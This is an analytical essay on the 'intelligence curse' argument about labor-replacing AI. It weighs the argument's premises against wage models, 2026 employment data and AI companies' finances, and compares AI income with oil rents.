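# The intelligence curse argument about AI, labor and political power

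## What does the intelligence curse argument say?

The intelligence curse is the claim that once AI can do most of the work people now do for pay, the states and companies that adopt it will lose their incentives to invest in people. Their income will come from AI, much as some governments' income comes from oil, and spending on schools, wages or welfare will no longer bring them a return.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, two writers on AI, developed the idea over the winter of 2024–25. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is the fullest statement of it and takes much of its vocabulary from the study of oil states.

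### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. Drago and Laine use OpenAI's, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A single system that wrote a company's software, kept its books and planned its advertising better than the current staff would go a long way toward meeting this definition.

Labor-replacing AI is a more demanding condition, and it is the one the argument depends on. It means that nearly all the tasks people do for wages, physical as well as mental, have lost their market value because AI does them better, faster or more cheaply. Drago and Laine contrast this with ordinary office technology by imagining a large employer. In the 2000s, the employer buys everyone a laptop, and its analysts get more done but are still needed. In 2030, the same employer can run a system that does any junior task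 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than a junior employee costs. (These figures are illustrative.) The company would then have little reason to keep hiring juniors.

The texts switch between "AGI" and "labor-replacing AI", but the difference affects when the argument applies. If robots lag behind software, as Drago and Laine expect, a system could beat people at most valuable work and still leave plenty of paid jobs in plumbing or nursing. AGI in OpenAI's sense might therefore exist for some years before labor-replacing AI did, and the argument would apply in full only once labor-replacing AI existed.

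Economic rent is income from controlling something scarce, above what it takes to keep that thing in use. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $20 to extract, including a normal return on the equipment, and sells for $70. The remaining $50 is rent, which goes to whoever controls the well. A rentier state gets most of its revenue from such rents and little from taxing its people's work. Saudi Arabia is a clear example, with 75% of its state revenue coming from oil, according to Drago and Laine. They also count Norway as a rentier state, though it gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil and fits the definition poorly.

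The resource curse is the finding that resource-rich countries tend to have slower growth, less democracy or worse public services than comparable countries. Economists and political scientists still dispute it. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of Congo, where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion. Congo has also had a long history of war, so this example alone is weak evidence for the resource curse.

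Powerful actors are states, corporations and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape how other people live, such as a finance ministry that decides how many schools to build or a company with a hundred thousand employees. The people whose lives they shape are "regular people". In an interview with the Limitless Podcast, the two authors explained that this term means more or less everyone, especially those who own no capital.

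### The premises

Drago and Laine do not number their steps, but the argument comes apart into five.

1. AI comes to do most economically valuable work, because it does that work better, faster or more cheaply than people.
2. Income then goes to whoever controls AI and the other non-human inputs, such as land, energy, data centers and robots.
3. Powerful actors invest in people for two reasons: people bring them a return, through taxes or profits, and people affect their hold on power, through votes or credible threats of revolt.
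4. Both of these reasons weaken once AI does the work.
5. So, unless something is done to change this, powerful actors invest less in people.

Premise 3 is the argument's theory of politics. A government that taxes earnings can raise its rates only so far, since it can only tax what people produce. To collect more, it has to make them more productive. Drago and Laine argue that this is why states build schools and roads, run reliable courts and maintain a safety net for people who take risks. Companies behave similarly. Silicon Valley firms have offered programmers free meals and laundry because they might otherwise have left for a competitor. Programmers and taxpayers both have leverage, meaning they can obtain concessions because someone else needs their work, votes, spending or obedience.

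Premise 4 makes two claims that need different support. The first, that people stop bringing in a return, follows fairly directly from premises 1 and 2. If wages disappear, so do taxes on wages, and a better-educated population adds nothing to revenue. Drago and Laine expect governments to rely on corporate taxes instead. In 2022, those taxes made up 11.5% of the average state's revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine propose the revenue mix as a gauge of the curse, which they take to be setting in when a rich state's accounts start to resemble an oil state's.

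It does not follow from premises 1 and 2 that people also lose their influence over those in power, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. Most retired people, for example, will never pay tax on a wage again, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, presumably in part because they vote. Drago and Laine argue that people in autocracies would lose influence because better surveillance would let a regime detect nearly every serious threat, and cheap autonomous drones could put down an armed uprising. They are much less definite about democracies. They expect weak ones to collapse, but count on voters in stable ones to override the new incentives.

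The conclusion concerns investment rather than demand. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, and critics have cited this as a reason some jobs are safe. Drago and Laine accept that this demand would survive, but reply that the state would no longer have a reason to fund the school, and that parents without wages could not pay for it either.

### Three texts in five months

Laine published the first piece, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, under a pen name on 28 December (L Rudolf L, 2024). He argued that labor-replacing AI makes non-human inputs more important relative to people, so society has less incentive to care about people, while those who already hold power become more effective and harder to dislodge. Many readers took "capital" to mean only money, and he added a note saying he also meant physical capital such as factories.

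He worried less about poverty than about a static society. At present, rich investors struggle to buy talent because they have to find gifted people, judge them and persuade them, and gifted people often want something other than money. But anyone who can pay for the computing can copy an AI that does research. In the revised essay, which became a chapter of the joint series, even the best outcome is a richer, more unequal and permanently static version of Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without capital can change much.

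Drago had meanwhile noticed a resemblance to oil states. He told the Limitless Podcast that the two worked in the same office building and began talking about it shortly after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which made AGI suddenly look closer. *The Intelligence Curse*, a post Drago published in January 2025 under the same title as the later series, named the phenomenon and compared it to the resource curse. He put the chance of AGI within one to twenty years at more than 90%, and he expected society to be locked into an outcome one to five years after systems that beat people at most economic activity became widely available. None of the five premises depends on those dates, so if AGI takes until 2070, the argument applies later.

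Drago assumes, in a footnote to the same post, that AI systems will do what their controllers ask and that nobody will have built them to serve human values at large. The argument does need this assumption, so the curse is a problem about what people do with obedient machines. AI systems escaping human control would be a different and possibly worse problem, in which the incentives of governments and companies may hardly matter.

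The joint seven-chapter series followed in April 2025. The January post had deferred the question of solutions, and the authors told the Limitless Podcast that they spent the next three or four months looking for some. The longest chapter presents the solutions they found: technology to prevent AI catastrophes without centralizing control, AI that augments workers and answers to individual users, and stronger democratic institutions.

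Drago and Laine also added a forecast at the start of the argument and more history in the middle. The forecast, which they call pyramid replacement, is that AI will empty company hierarchies from the entry level upward, at first because firms stop hiring juniors and only later because they dismiss people. They added the history so that the argument would not depend on the example of oil. In one example, bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have it, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm much of the population, so massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread out and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine draw on work about competition between states to argue that technology changes which kinds of society can survive against their rivals. Farming favored hierarchy, while industry favored educated workers with some freedom. On this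 view, ordinary people have been treated well since industrialization in large part because treating them well helped societies compete, and there is no guarantee that it will continue to help.

The wording also changed, mostly toward caution. In January, Drago wrote that control of AGI "will be concentrated" in a few hands and that rentier states end in abject poverty "in most cases". By April, Drago and Laine wrote that control would "likely" be concentrated and that rentier states end in such poverty "in many cases". They strengthened one claim, arguing that AI and robotics would also replace the people who run a state's ministries and army, whom an oil state still needs. This is one reason they expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse.

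### A claim about incentives or a prediction?

It is hard to tell how strong a claim Drago and Laine are making, because their wording varies. In their introduction they write that powerful actors "no longer have an incentive to care about regular people", and their formal definition also says that those actors lose their incentives entirely. In the next chapter the actors "could" lose them, and in the chapter on remedies the curse only "weakens institutional incentives to care about humans". A government with no incentive to fund schools would keep them open only out of goodwill or habit, while one whose incentive had fallen by half might close some schools or might notice no difference.

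People often act against their incentives, so it is also uncertain how closely powerful actors would follow theirs. In places Drago and Laine write as if they always would, saying that powerful actors "won't invest" in people because doing so brings no return. Elsewhere they grant that an incentive does not settle what a society will do, that cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia, and that the path they describe is not inevitable. Drago also said on the Limitless Podcast that neglect is not guaranteed, but that without the economic incentive people would be relying on goodwill, which he does not trust to last.

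The series gives two accounts of why states treat people well. Premise 3 is introduced with the remark that powerful actors do not care about anyone out of the goodness of their hearts. But in the chapter that grew out of Laine's essay, Drago and Laine first list moral and political change since the Enlightenment, then affluence and better technology, and only then incentives. AI would add to affluence and have some complicated effect on morals. If that longer list is right, losing the incentives would remove one of several reasons states treat people well, and how much worse the treatment became would depend on how much that reason had mattered. Laine seems to have seen this early on. In a reply under his original post, he thought it far from certain that competition would leave nothing for human welfare, partly because a trivial share of such a rich economy might be enough to keep everyone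 prosperous.

The comparison with oil needs a similar adjustment. Drago's January post argues that AGI looks more like a resource than a technology, and it compares buying intelligence to filling a car at a gas station. When a commenter objected that AGI need not behave like a resource, Drago answered that he was claiming only that the incentives are similar. On the Limitless Podcast he called the resource curse an analogy and said it was not the only evidence. This retreat is sensible, and it means that a difference between oil and AI, such as AI models going out of date while oil sits in the ground, is an objection only if it changes who gets the income or what they need from other people.

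The claim comes in several strengths. The version worth testing is that if labor-replacing AI arrives and people still control it, powerful actors will have much weaker incentives to invest in ordinary people, weak enough that investment will fall unless elections, moral commitment or deliberate policy sustain it. A stronger version, in which incentives must vanish and neglect must follow, is refuted by a single surviving reason to spend on people, such as an election the government could lose. A weaker version, in which incentives shift only a little, is nearly impossible to refute and not very interesting. The version worth testing would be refuted if many governments, including some that could not be voted out, kept funding schools for decades after wage tax revenue had disappeared. One government doing so for a few years would not be enough, since inertia could explain it.

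## Would AI remove the need for human labor?

The rest of the argument depends on its first premise, that AI will come to do most of the work people now do for pay. Drago and Laine support that premise partly with a forecast of how companies would change and partly with economists' models of wages. They published the forecast in April 2025, and there is now more than a year of payroll data since then.

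### How a company would lose its staff

Pyramid replacement is a forecast about medium and large white-collar companies, which have many junior employees and few senior ones. People leave at every level, and the company replaces them by recruiting graduates, giving them its simplest tasks and promoting those who learn how the business works. Drago and Laine expect the first AI agents able to do these tasks to be slightly better than a beginner and much cheaper, but still prone to glitches. In their forecast, a company falls behind its competitors if it ignores the agents and suffers from the glitches if it dismisses all its juniors at once, so most companies keep their current staff and hire fewer beginners. This is the first of six stages.

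In the second stage, the agents need less supervision, so the company stops entry-level hiring and recruits fewer people for the level above. By the third, the remaining beginners are slowing the work down. Managers hesitate to dismiss them, out of inertia and because layoffs look bad, until a recession or a poor quarterly report gives them a reason. Shareholders then press for the same cost cuts they have seen at rivals. AI takes over almost every role in the fourth stage, and in the fifth only the top executives remain, directing many agents. In the last stage, a few boards decide that AI runs the company better than its executives do, and dismiss the executives too. Drago and Laine call this stage their most speculative. They think long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead for years.

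They also concede that regulation, unions, skeptical executives and high running costs could slow the process down, and that a company without strong competitors has less reason to hurry. Software engineers might be replaced well before equally senior people in other departments, and senior staff whose work depends on prestige or personal relationships would be harder to replace than beginners. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discussed another barrier, tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up on the job and rarely write down.

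Another obstacle is that today's beginners are the only source of experienced staff in ten years' time. A company that stops hiring them is betting that AI will be able to do the senior jobs by then or that it can poach staff from rivals that kept training people, which not every company can do. If AI stalled after the second stage, companies would run short of senior staff and have to recruit beginners again. Competition makes the early stages likely once the agents are good enough, but the later stages depend on AI continuing to improve.

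### Money in place of talent

Laine's chapter of the series makes the broader claim that AI turns capital into an increasingly general substitute for labor. The power loom replaced weavers, but a weaver could learn another trade that no machine could do. A data center running sufficiently good AI could also do the office jobs a displaced worker might move into, and robots would eventually do the manual jobs.

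He therefore expects investors to copy AI researchers instead of searching for gifted people. Competition among the copies would keep the price low. The AI would also do dull work that a great mathematician may refuse, such as spending a career checking software.

People with talent and no capital would also lose from this change, because they have often gained influence by being unusually good at something. Laine suggests that a venture capital fund might no longer need founders if it could turn its money directly into hundreds of start-ups run by AI. He thinks the era of human achievement in the sciences may end within a few years, since AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. In his view, thinkers such as Keynes and Rawls had influence partly because genius was rare, and if AI produced a great many ideologies, any single one might go unnoticed. He expects politics to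 change least, because most people probably want human politicians and because politicians write the rules.

The claim about talented outsiders is weaker than the claim about copying. If a year of an AI analyst's work costs $10,000, people with modest savings can hire help they couldn't afford before, and Drago and Laine agree that AI has so far made it easier to start a company. An outsider with a better idea of what to build would still have an advantage over the fund. That advantage disappears only when AI also supplies good judgment, because anyone can then buy it and the people who can buy the most will win.

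### When do wages rise, and when do they collapse?

On wages, Drago and Laine rely mainly on a model by the economists Korinek and Suh. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) divides all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity. Korinek and Suh prefer to measure complexity by how much computing a machine needs to do the task. Adding up a column of figures takes almost none, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal, although people find it easy. Both machines and people can do the tasks below a frontier of automation, but only people can do those above it. The frontier rises steadily as computing improves.

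People often object that technology creates new jobs. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, means deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If machines can do the small tasks that make up a new job, they can do the job.

In the model, doing more of one task does little to make up for neglecting another. A hospital, for example, gains little from unlimited scans if nobody is free to operate. Automation therefore raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks only people can do, but it also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer of those tasks. The productivity effect is larger at first, but crowding eventually outweighs it, so wages rise and then fall.

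When labor stops being scarce depends on how many machines there are. Let L be the number of workers and K the stock of machines, measured by the number of workers they could replace on automated tasks. Labor stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches K / (K + L). With ten times as many machines as workers, that share is 10/11, or about 91%. Past this point there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do work that machines can do as well, and nobody can charge more than the machine costs. When Korinek and Suh write that wages "collapse", they mean that wages fall to what the equivalent machine earns, which need not be zero.

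Wages can fall suddenly, and the rise beforehand gives workers no warning. In the example with ten times as many machines as workers, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall at around 83%, and lose about 85% of their value by the time the share reaches 91%.

The threshold also moves, because people save and invest, and more machines make human labor scarce again. The long-run outcome depends first on whether the tasks that only people can do ever run out. They might, since the brain has finite computing power, and then wages collapse no matter how much people save. If they never run out, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds. The values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations imply that wages collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18% a year, because capital cannot accumulate fast enough. If the share shrinks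 by between 9% and 18% a year, wages keep growing and workers eventually receive nearly all income, because the few tasks only they can do limit total output. These percentages are illustrative, but in this model a moderate change in the speed of automation could determine whether workers receive nearly all income or almost none.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
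|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before the tasks run out |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink fast at first, then leave a long tail | Collapse early and recover from around year 9 |

The hopeful first case is fragile. When Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25, even though the human-only tasks never run out. But AI that sped up research could raise the return to every input, including human work.

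Drago and Laine write that this model "demonstrates that by default, wages plummet". They mention in a caption the case in which wages recover, but omit the one in which wages never fall. The model has no default outcome, because it works out what follows from each assumption about tasks. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave business as usual and the two AGI scenarios a probability of more than 10% each, which leaves the question open. Korinek and Suh add in their current abstract that wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. The model does support the claim that if machines can do every task, human wages fall to the cost of having machines do the same work. The intelligence curse argument depends on that claim, but it also depends on labor-replacing AI arriving. The model doesn't predict whether it will, because it takes the speed of automation as given.

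### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that a wage equal to a machine's earnings might eventually be too low to buy a person's food. Such a wage might still be good if machines were productive enough. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can substitute for people in all tasks, including physical ones, which is close to what Drago and Laine call labor-replacing AI.

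He describes three mechanisms. The first is that AI could add to the supply of labor faster than people can build the capital that labor works with. For example, the world's supply of computing doubles every few years, but doubling the American railroad network would be a huge undertaking. He uses a standard formula in which output is A × L^a × K^b. A stands for technology, L for labor and K for capital, and the exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labor and capital. The wage is the output that one more worker adds. If a is 0.6, then ten times as much labor with the same capital and technology cuts the wage by about 60%.

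Barnett's second mechanism is a shortage of land. Capital could catch up with the larger supply of labor, since AI would help to build it, but land could not. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in the production function, multiplying both labor and capital by ten still cuts the wage by about 20%, and further growth cuts it more. A shortage of farmland held wages near subsistence in much the same way for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution.

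The third mechanism removes the lower limit on wages. In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below the cost of survival, because workers would die and the labor supply would shrink. An AI worker needs only electricity and hardware, which may cost less than keeping a person alive.

In January 2025, Barnett put the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 before 2045 and 2 in 3 before 2125. Drago and Laine quote both figures. The first implies that he thought wages would probably stay above subsistence for the next twenty years. He also considered it plausible that AI-driven innovation would raise wages for many years after AGI was widely used. He is pessimistic about the long run, when technology approaches physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number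 of atoms in the observable universe, so growth must eventually slow and scarce land must start to matter again.

The intelligence curse does not require wages to fall below subsistence, though. Wages could be high enough to feed a family comfortably and still make up such a small share of a vast economy that no government would depend on taxing them.

Low wages need not mean poverty either, a point Barnett has come to stress. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people vastly better off, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. If they are right, losing wages would not be disastrous for living standards, but people would still lose leverage, because those living on a pension or state benefit can't go on strike.

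### What might keep people in work?

Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing to comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. By the same reasoning, even if AI were better at everything, people could specialize in the work where its advantage over them was smallest.

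Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't determine how high the wage will be. The surgeon hires a secretary because her own time is limited. If she could run copies of herself for a dollar an hour, the copies would do the typing, and no secretary could charge more than that. Comparative advantage therefore protects wages only as long as AI capacity is scarce enough to have better uses. That scarcity might last quite a while. Korinek and Suh expect computing to earn very high returns during an adjustment period, which may be long, before it becomes abundant and earns the same returns as other capital.

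Tasks that AI cannot do are a better defense, because people who do them gain when AI makes everything else cheaper. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, examines this kind of partial automation. In its extreme scenario, output is 32% higher by 2030 and wages for cognitive work end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would, and people move into them from office work. This would be hard on many office workers, but the economy would still depend on human labor.

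Drago and Laine reply that manual work will protect workers only temporarily, because they expect self-driving vehicles, factory robots and eventually general-purpose robots to take these jobs as well. Korinek and Suh describe how, if workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars could earn more and more while most people's labor lost its value. Some people could then achieve exceptional success for longer than Laine expects, but this wouldn't help anyone else much.

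Customers may also value some work because a person does it. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, discusses this "relational sector" as something that might stay scarce. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests and judges, "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of them could keep wages rising even when machines can do everything. Drago and Laine object that people without wages could not pay for such services, but the owners of AI could hire human nurses, musicians and tutors, who could then hire one another. These services would still have to employ a large share of the population at good wages, and it is unclear how much human company rich people would want to buy.

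### What has happened to employment so far?

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could take over, then compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

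They found no sign of mass displacement. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in the other occupations. This gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

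So far this looks like the first stage of pyramid replacement. Companies have hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but have not let more of them go. Employment has fallen mainly where people use Claude to hand over whole tasks, and has been flat or grown where they mostly work alongside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books, which is most of what a new graduate has, and complements the knowledge they gain from experience. Drago and Laine cannot be credited with predicting the whole pattern, because the decline began before they wrote.

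Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When the first version of the study appeared in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). That explanation fits the new data poorly. In a version of the sample that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates only reduces this to 17.8. By contrast, adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons other than AI, but if AI replaces the knowledge that degrees certify, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in ADP's data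 than in national surveys.

Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for changes in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared how junior hiring changed in occupations, regions and firms with more or less exposure to AI and to working from home. Many of the same jobs are exposed to both, so either one can look responsible when studied alone. When they estimated the two effects together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching experienced colleagues, and both are harder when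 everyone works from home.

The timing also supports this explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT existed. AI cannot have started that decline, although it may have prolonged it. The same report describes a New York Fed analysis that links rising unemployment among young graduates to remote-capable jobs and finds that AI does not explain the rise. Temple University's *Remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a working paper by the economist Joshua Mask, who also found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

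Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's measure, the gap fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. The two teams get different results when they test both causes together, but they also used different data. Brynjolfsson's team counted people on American payrolls, while Lambert and Schindler counted new hires and job advertisements in four countries. The explanations may also be compatible. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that people could send back and forth by computer, and that such tasks are easy to pass on to AI.

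A generally weak job market probably also explains part of the decline in junior hiring. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the cause. This is good evidence that AI is not the only cause, but it does not explain why, among people of the same age, employment fell in exposed occupations and grew in the others. AI has plausibly contributed to the decline, but nobody has established how much.

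Even a firm answer would reveal little about whether AI will fully replace human labor. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise until machines can do most tasks, so healthy labor market totals in 2026 don't show whether a collapse will follow. Comparing occupations exposed to AI with other occupations would also miss any effect that reached all of them equally.

If pyramid replacement is happening, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs should spread to older workers over time. In the sample that goes back to 2018, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed jobs are about 5 points behind those in the least exposed, which could be due to chance, and there is essentially no gap at ages 35 to 40. Even a growing gap in the late twenties would be ambiguous. Someone who was 24 in 2022 is about 28 now, so if companies hired fewer beginners, they will now employ fewer 28-year-olds, even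 if AI has replaced no experienced workers. Dismissals of experienced staff would be clearer evidence. So far, separation rates in the ADP data have fallen at all ages and exposure levels, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

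## Is income from AI a rent like income from oil?

The second premise of the argument is that if machines did nearly all paid work, the income would go to whoever controls AI and the other non-human inputs. Drago and Laine support this premise by comparing AGI to oil in three ways. Both require enormous spending before they bring in any money. A few players would probably control AGI: the AI companies, the states that host them, and the firms that supply chips, robots, raw materials and electricity. And these players would not need the population to produce their income, just as a government can sell oil whether or not its citizens can read.

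Drago and Laine also give two reasons why AI would be worse than oil. Oil fields run dry and buyers may switch to other fuels, which gives the rulers of an oil state some incentive to build up other industries and train people to work in them. AI does not run out, and it keeps improving, so Drago and Laine expect this incentive to disappear. The second reason is that AI and robots could replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs.

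### Who would gain from replacing one employee?

Drago and Laine describe an AI system priced at $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than a junior employee, which implies a salary of about $50,000. If running the system costs $2,000 a year in electricity and hardware, replacing the employee frees up $48,000 a year, and who gets this money depends on the market.

| Market | Price of the AI system | Developer's gain | Chip or power supplier's gain | Gain of the employer and its customers |
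|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, charging the price in the example | $10,000 | $8,000 | None | $40,000 |
| One developer, charging as much as it can | Just under $50,000 | Almost $48,000 | None | Almost none |
| Competing developers | About $2,000 | Almost none | None | Almost $48,000 |
| Competing developers, with chips or power scarce | Just under $50,000 | Almost none | Almost $48,000 | Almost none |

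A developer without rivals would have little reason to charge only $10,000. Its price only has to stay below what an employee would accept, but that limit can fall. If people who have lost their jobs offer to do the work for $30,000, the developer can't charge more than that.

Competing developers with equally good systems would undercut one another until the price of using the systems came close to the cost of running them. The employer would keep the savings only until its competitors adopted the same technology and cut their prices. After that, the gain would go to customers. The former employee, as a customer, would pay a little less for many things, but she would have lost a salary of $50,000.

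Suppose there are only enough chips to replace one junior employee in ten. Employers bid for the limited capacity until it costs nearly as much as employing a person, and developers bid against each other for chips, so the money goes to whoever sells the chips. The other nine employees still have their jobs. Chip rents can therefore be very high while human labor is still valuable, and they might shrink by the time there are enough chips to replace everyone, unless chipmakers hold back supply.

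The table leaves out the cost of developing the system. Suppose development costs $6 billion, the system replaces a million employees, and a better one makes it obsolete after a year. The developer then has to recover $6,000 from each job. At a price of $10,000 its profit is $2,000 rather than $8,000, and at a price of $2,000 it goes bankrupt. Most of what looks like rent in the first row would pay for research.

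### Can a developer stop spending?

A commenter on Drago's January post based the main objection to the oil comparison on this cost. The owner of an oil field knows roughly what it is worth and can leave it alone for ten years without losing much. A developer that did nothing for ten years would have nothing left to sell, because its competitors are always trying to build something stronger or cheaper. It therefore can't live off rent and has to spend everything it earns on staying ahead. The commenter worried that companies in this race might treat ordinary people even worse than a comfortable rentier would, because they could spare nothing for them.

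The objection is strongest if rivals catch up quickly, and at present they do. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. For each day from January to late May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months, or six when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the earlier leading model's. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

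Open models may lag further behind than public tests indicate. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimize harder for the public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the real gap is almost twice as large. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture on which open models trailed by about seven months. But even a lag of eight months is very short compared with the life of an oil field.

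A short lead can still be valuable if customers need the newest model. An employer who is satisfied with last year's bookkeeping system has no reason to pay extra for this year's, so developers can charge a premium mainly for work that older models can't do. There is plenty of such work now. But once a system could do all paid tasks, an open model that matched it a few months later could do them too, and the leading developer could charge extra only if its system were faster or cheaper to run.

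OpenAI's finances fit the objection. The company expects its annual revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a five-year total of $840 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). Over the same period, it expects to spend $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports $262 billion of other spending, so OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in.

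Much of the spending goes into building new models. In an earlier OpenAI forecast reported by The Decoder, training accounted for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion the company expected to spend on training and running models by 2030. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was 33%, below its target of 46%. According to the Greek news report *OpenAI* (Reporter.gr, 2026), the company has also cut its prices considerably to compete with Anthropic and cheaper Chinese open-weight models. A company with a secure rent would not need to cut prices to compete.

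These losses don't rule out a future rent for OpenAI, since oil companies also lose money while drilling. Anthropic's accounts suggest that developers can at least cover their costs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It made its first operating profit between April and June, nearly $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. Its net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year came mostly from an accounting charge that grows when the company's valuation rises. Computing and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

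But Anthropic cannot stop spending either. According to a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express, its agreements for computing power, chips and data centers are worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, although some are conditional. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI develop better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. This is close to how the commenter describes the industry.

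So far the commenter is right about the developers, but the objection depends on the race staying close. If AI took over AI research and the leading company's models improved much faster as a result, the company's lead could grow from months to years. A government could also prolong a lead by banning open models or restricting chip sales. In either case, a developer might charge far more than its costs for a long time.

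### Who collects the rent now?

Much of what developers spend becomes income for their suppliers, whose accounts look more like an oil producer's. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used for AI, announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Its gross margin was 74.8%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). In the earlier example of a barrel of oil, rent was 71% of the price.

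The two percentages measure slightly different things. The cost of extracting the oil includes a normal return on the oil company's equipment, whereas Nvidia's gross margin is calculated before subtracting the cost of designing its next chips. Even after that cost, Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of its revenue. A profit of that size is hard to explain without scarcity.

Nvidia's suppliers also benefit from the shortage. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, and the company attributed most of the increase to long-term contracts for memory. If memory becomes the scarcest part of an AI system, memory makers can raise their prices and take a larger share of what customers are willing to pay.

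These rents may not last. High profits give other companies a reason to design chips and build factories, which takes years but is possible, whereas nobody can make a new oil field. Nvidia also has to keep improving its products, much as AI developers do. Like an oil producer, it earns a lot on each sale, but it can be less sure of earning as much in ten years.

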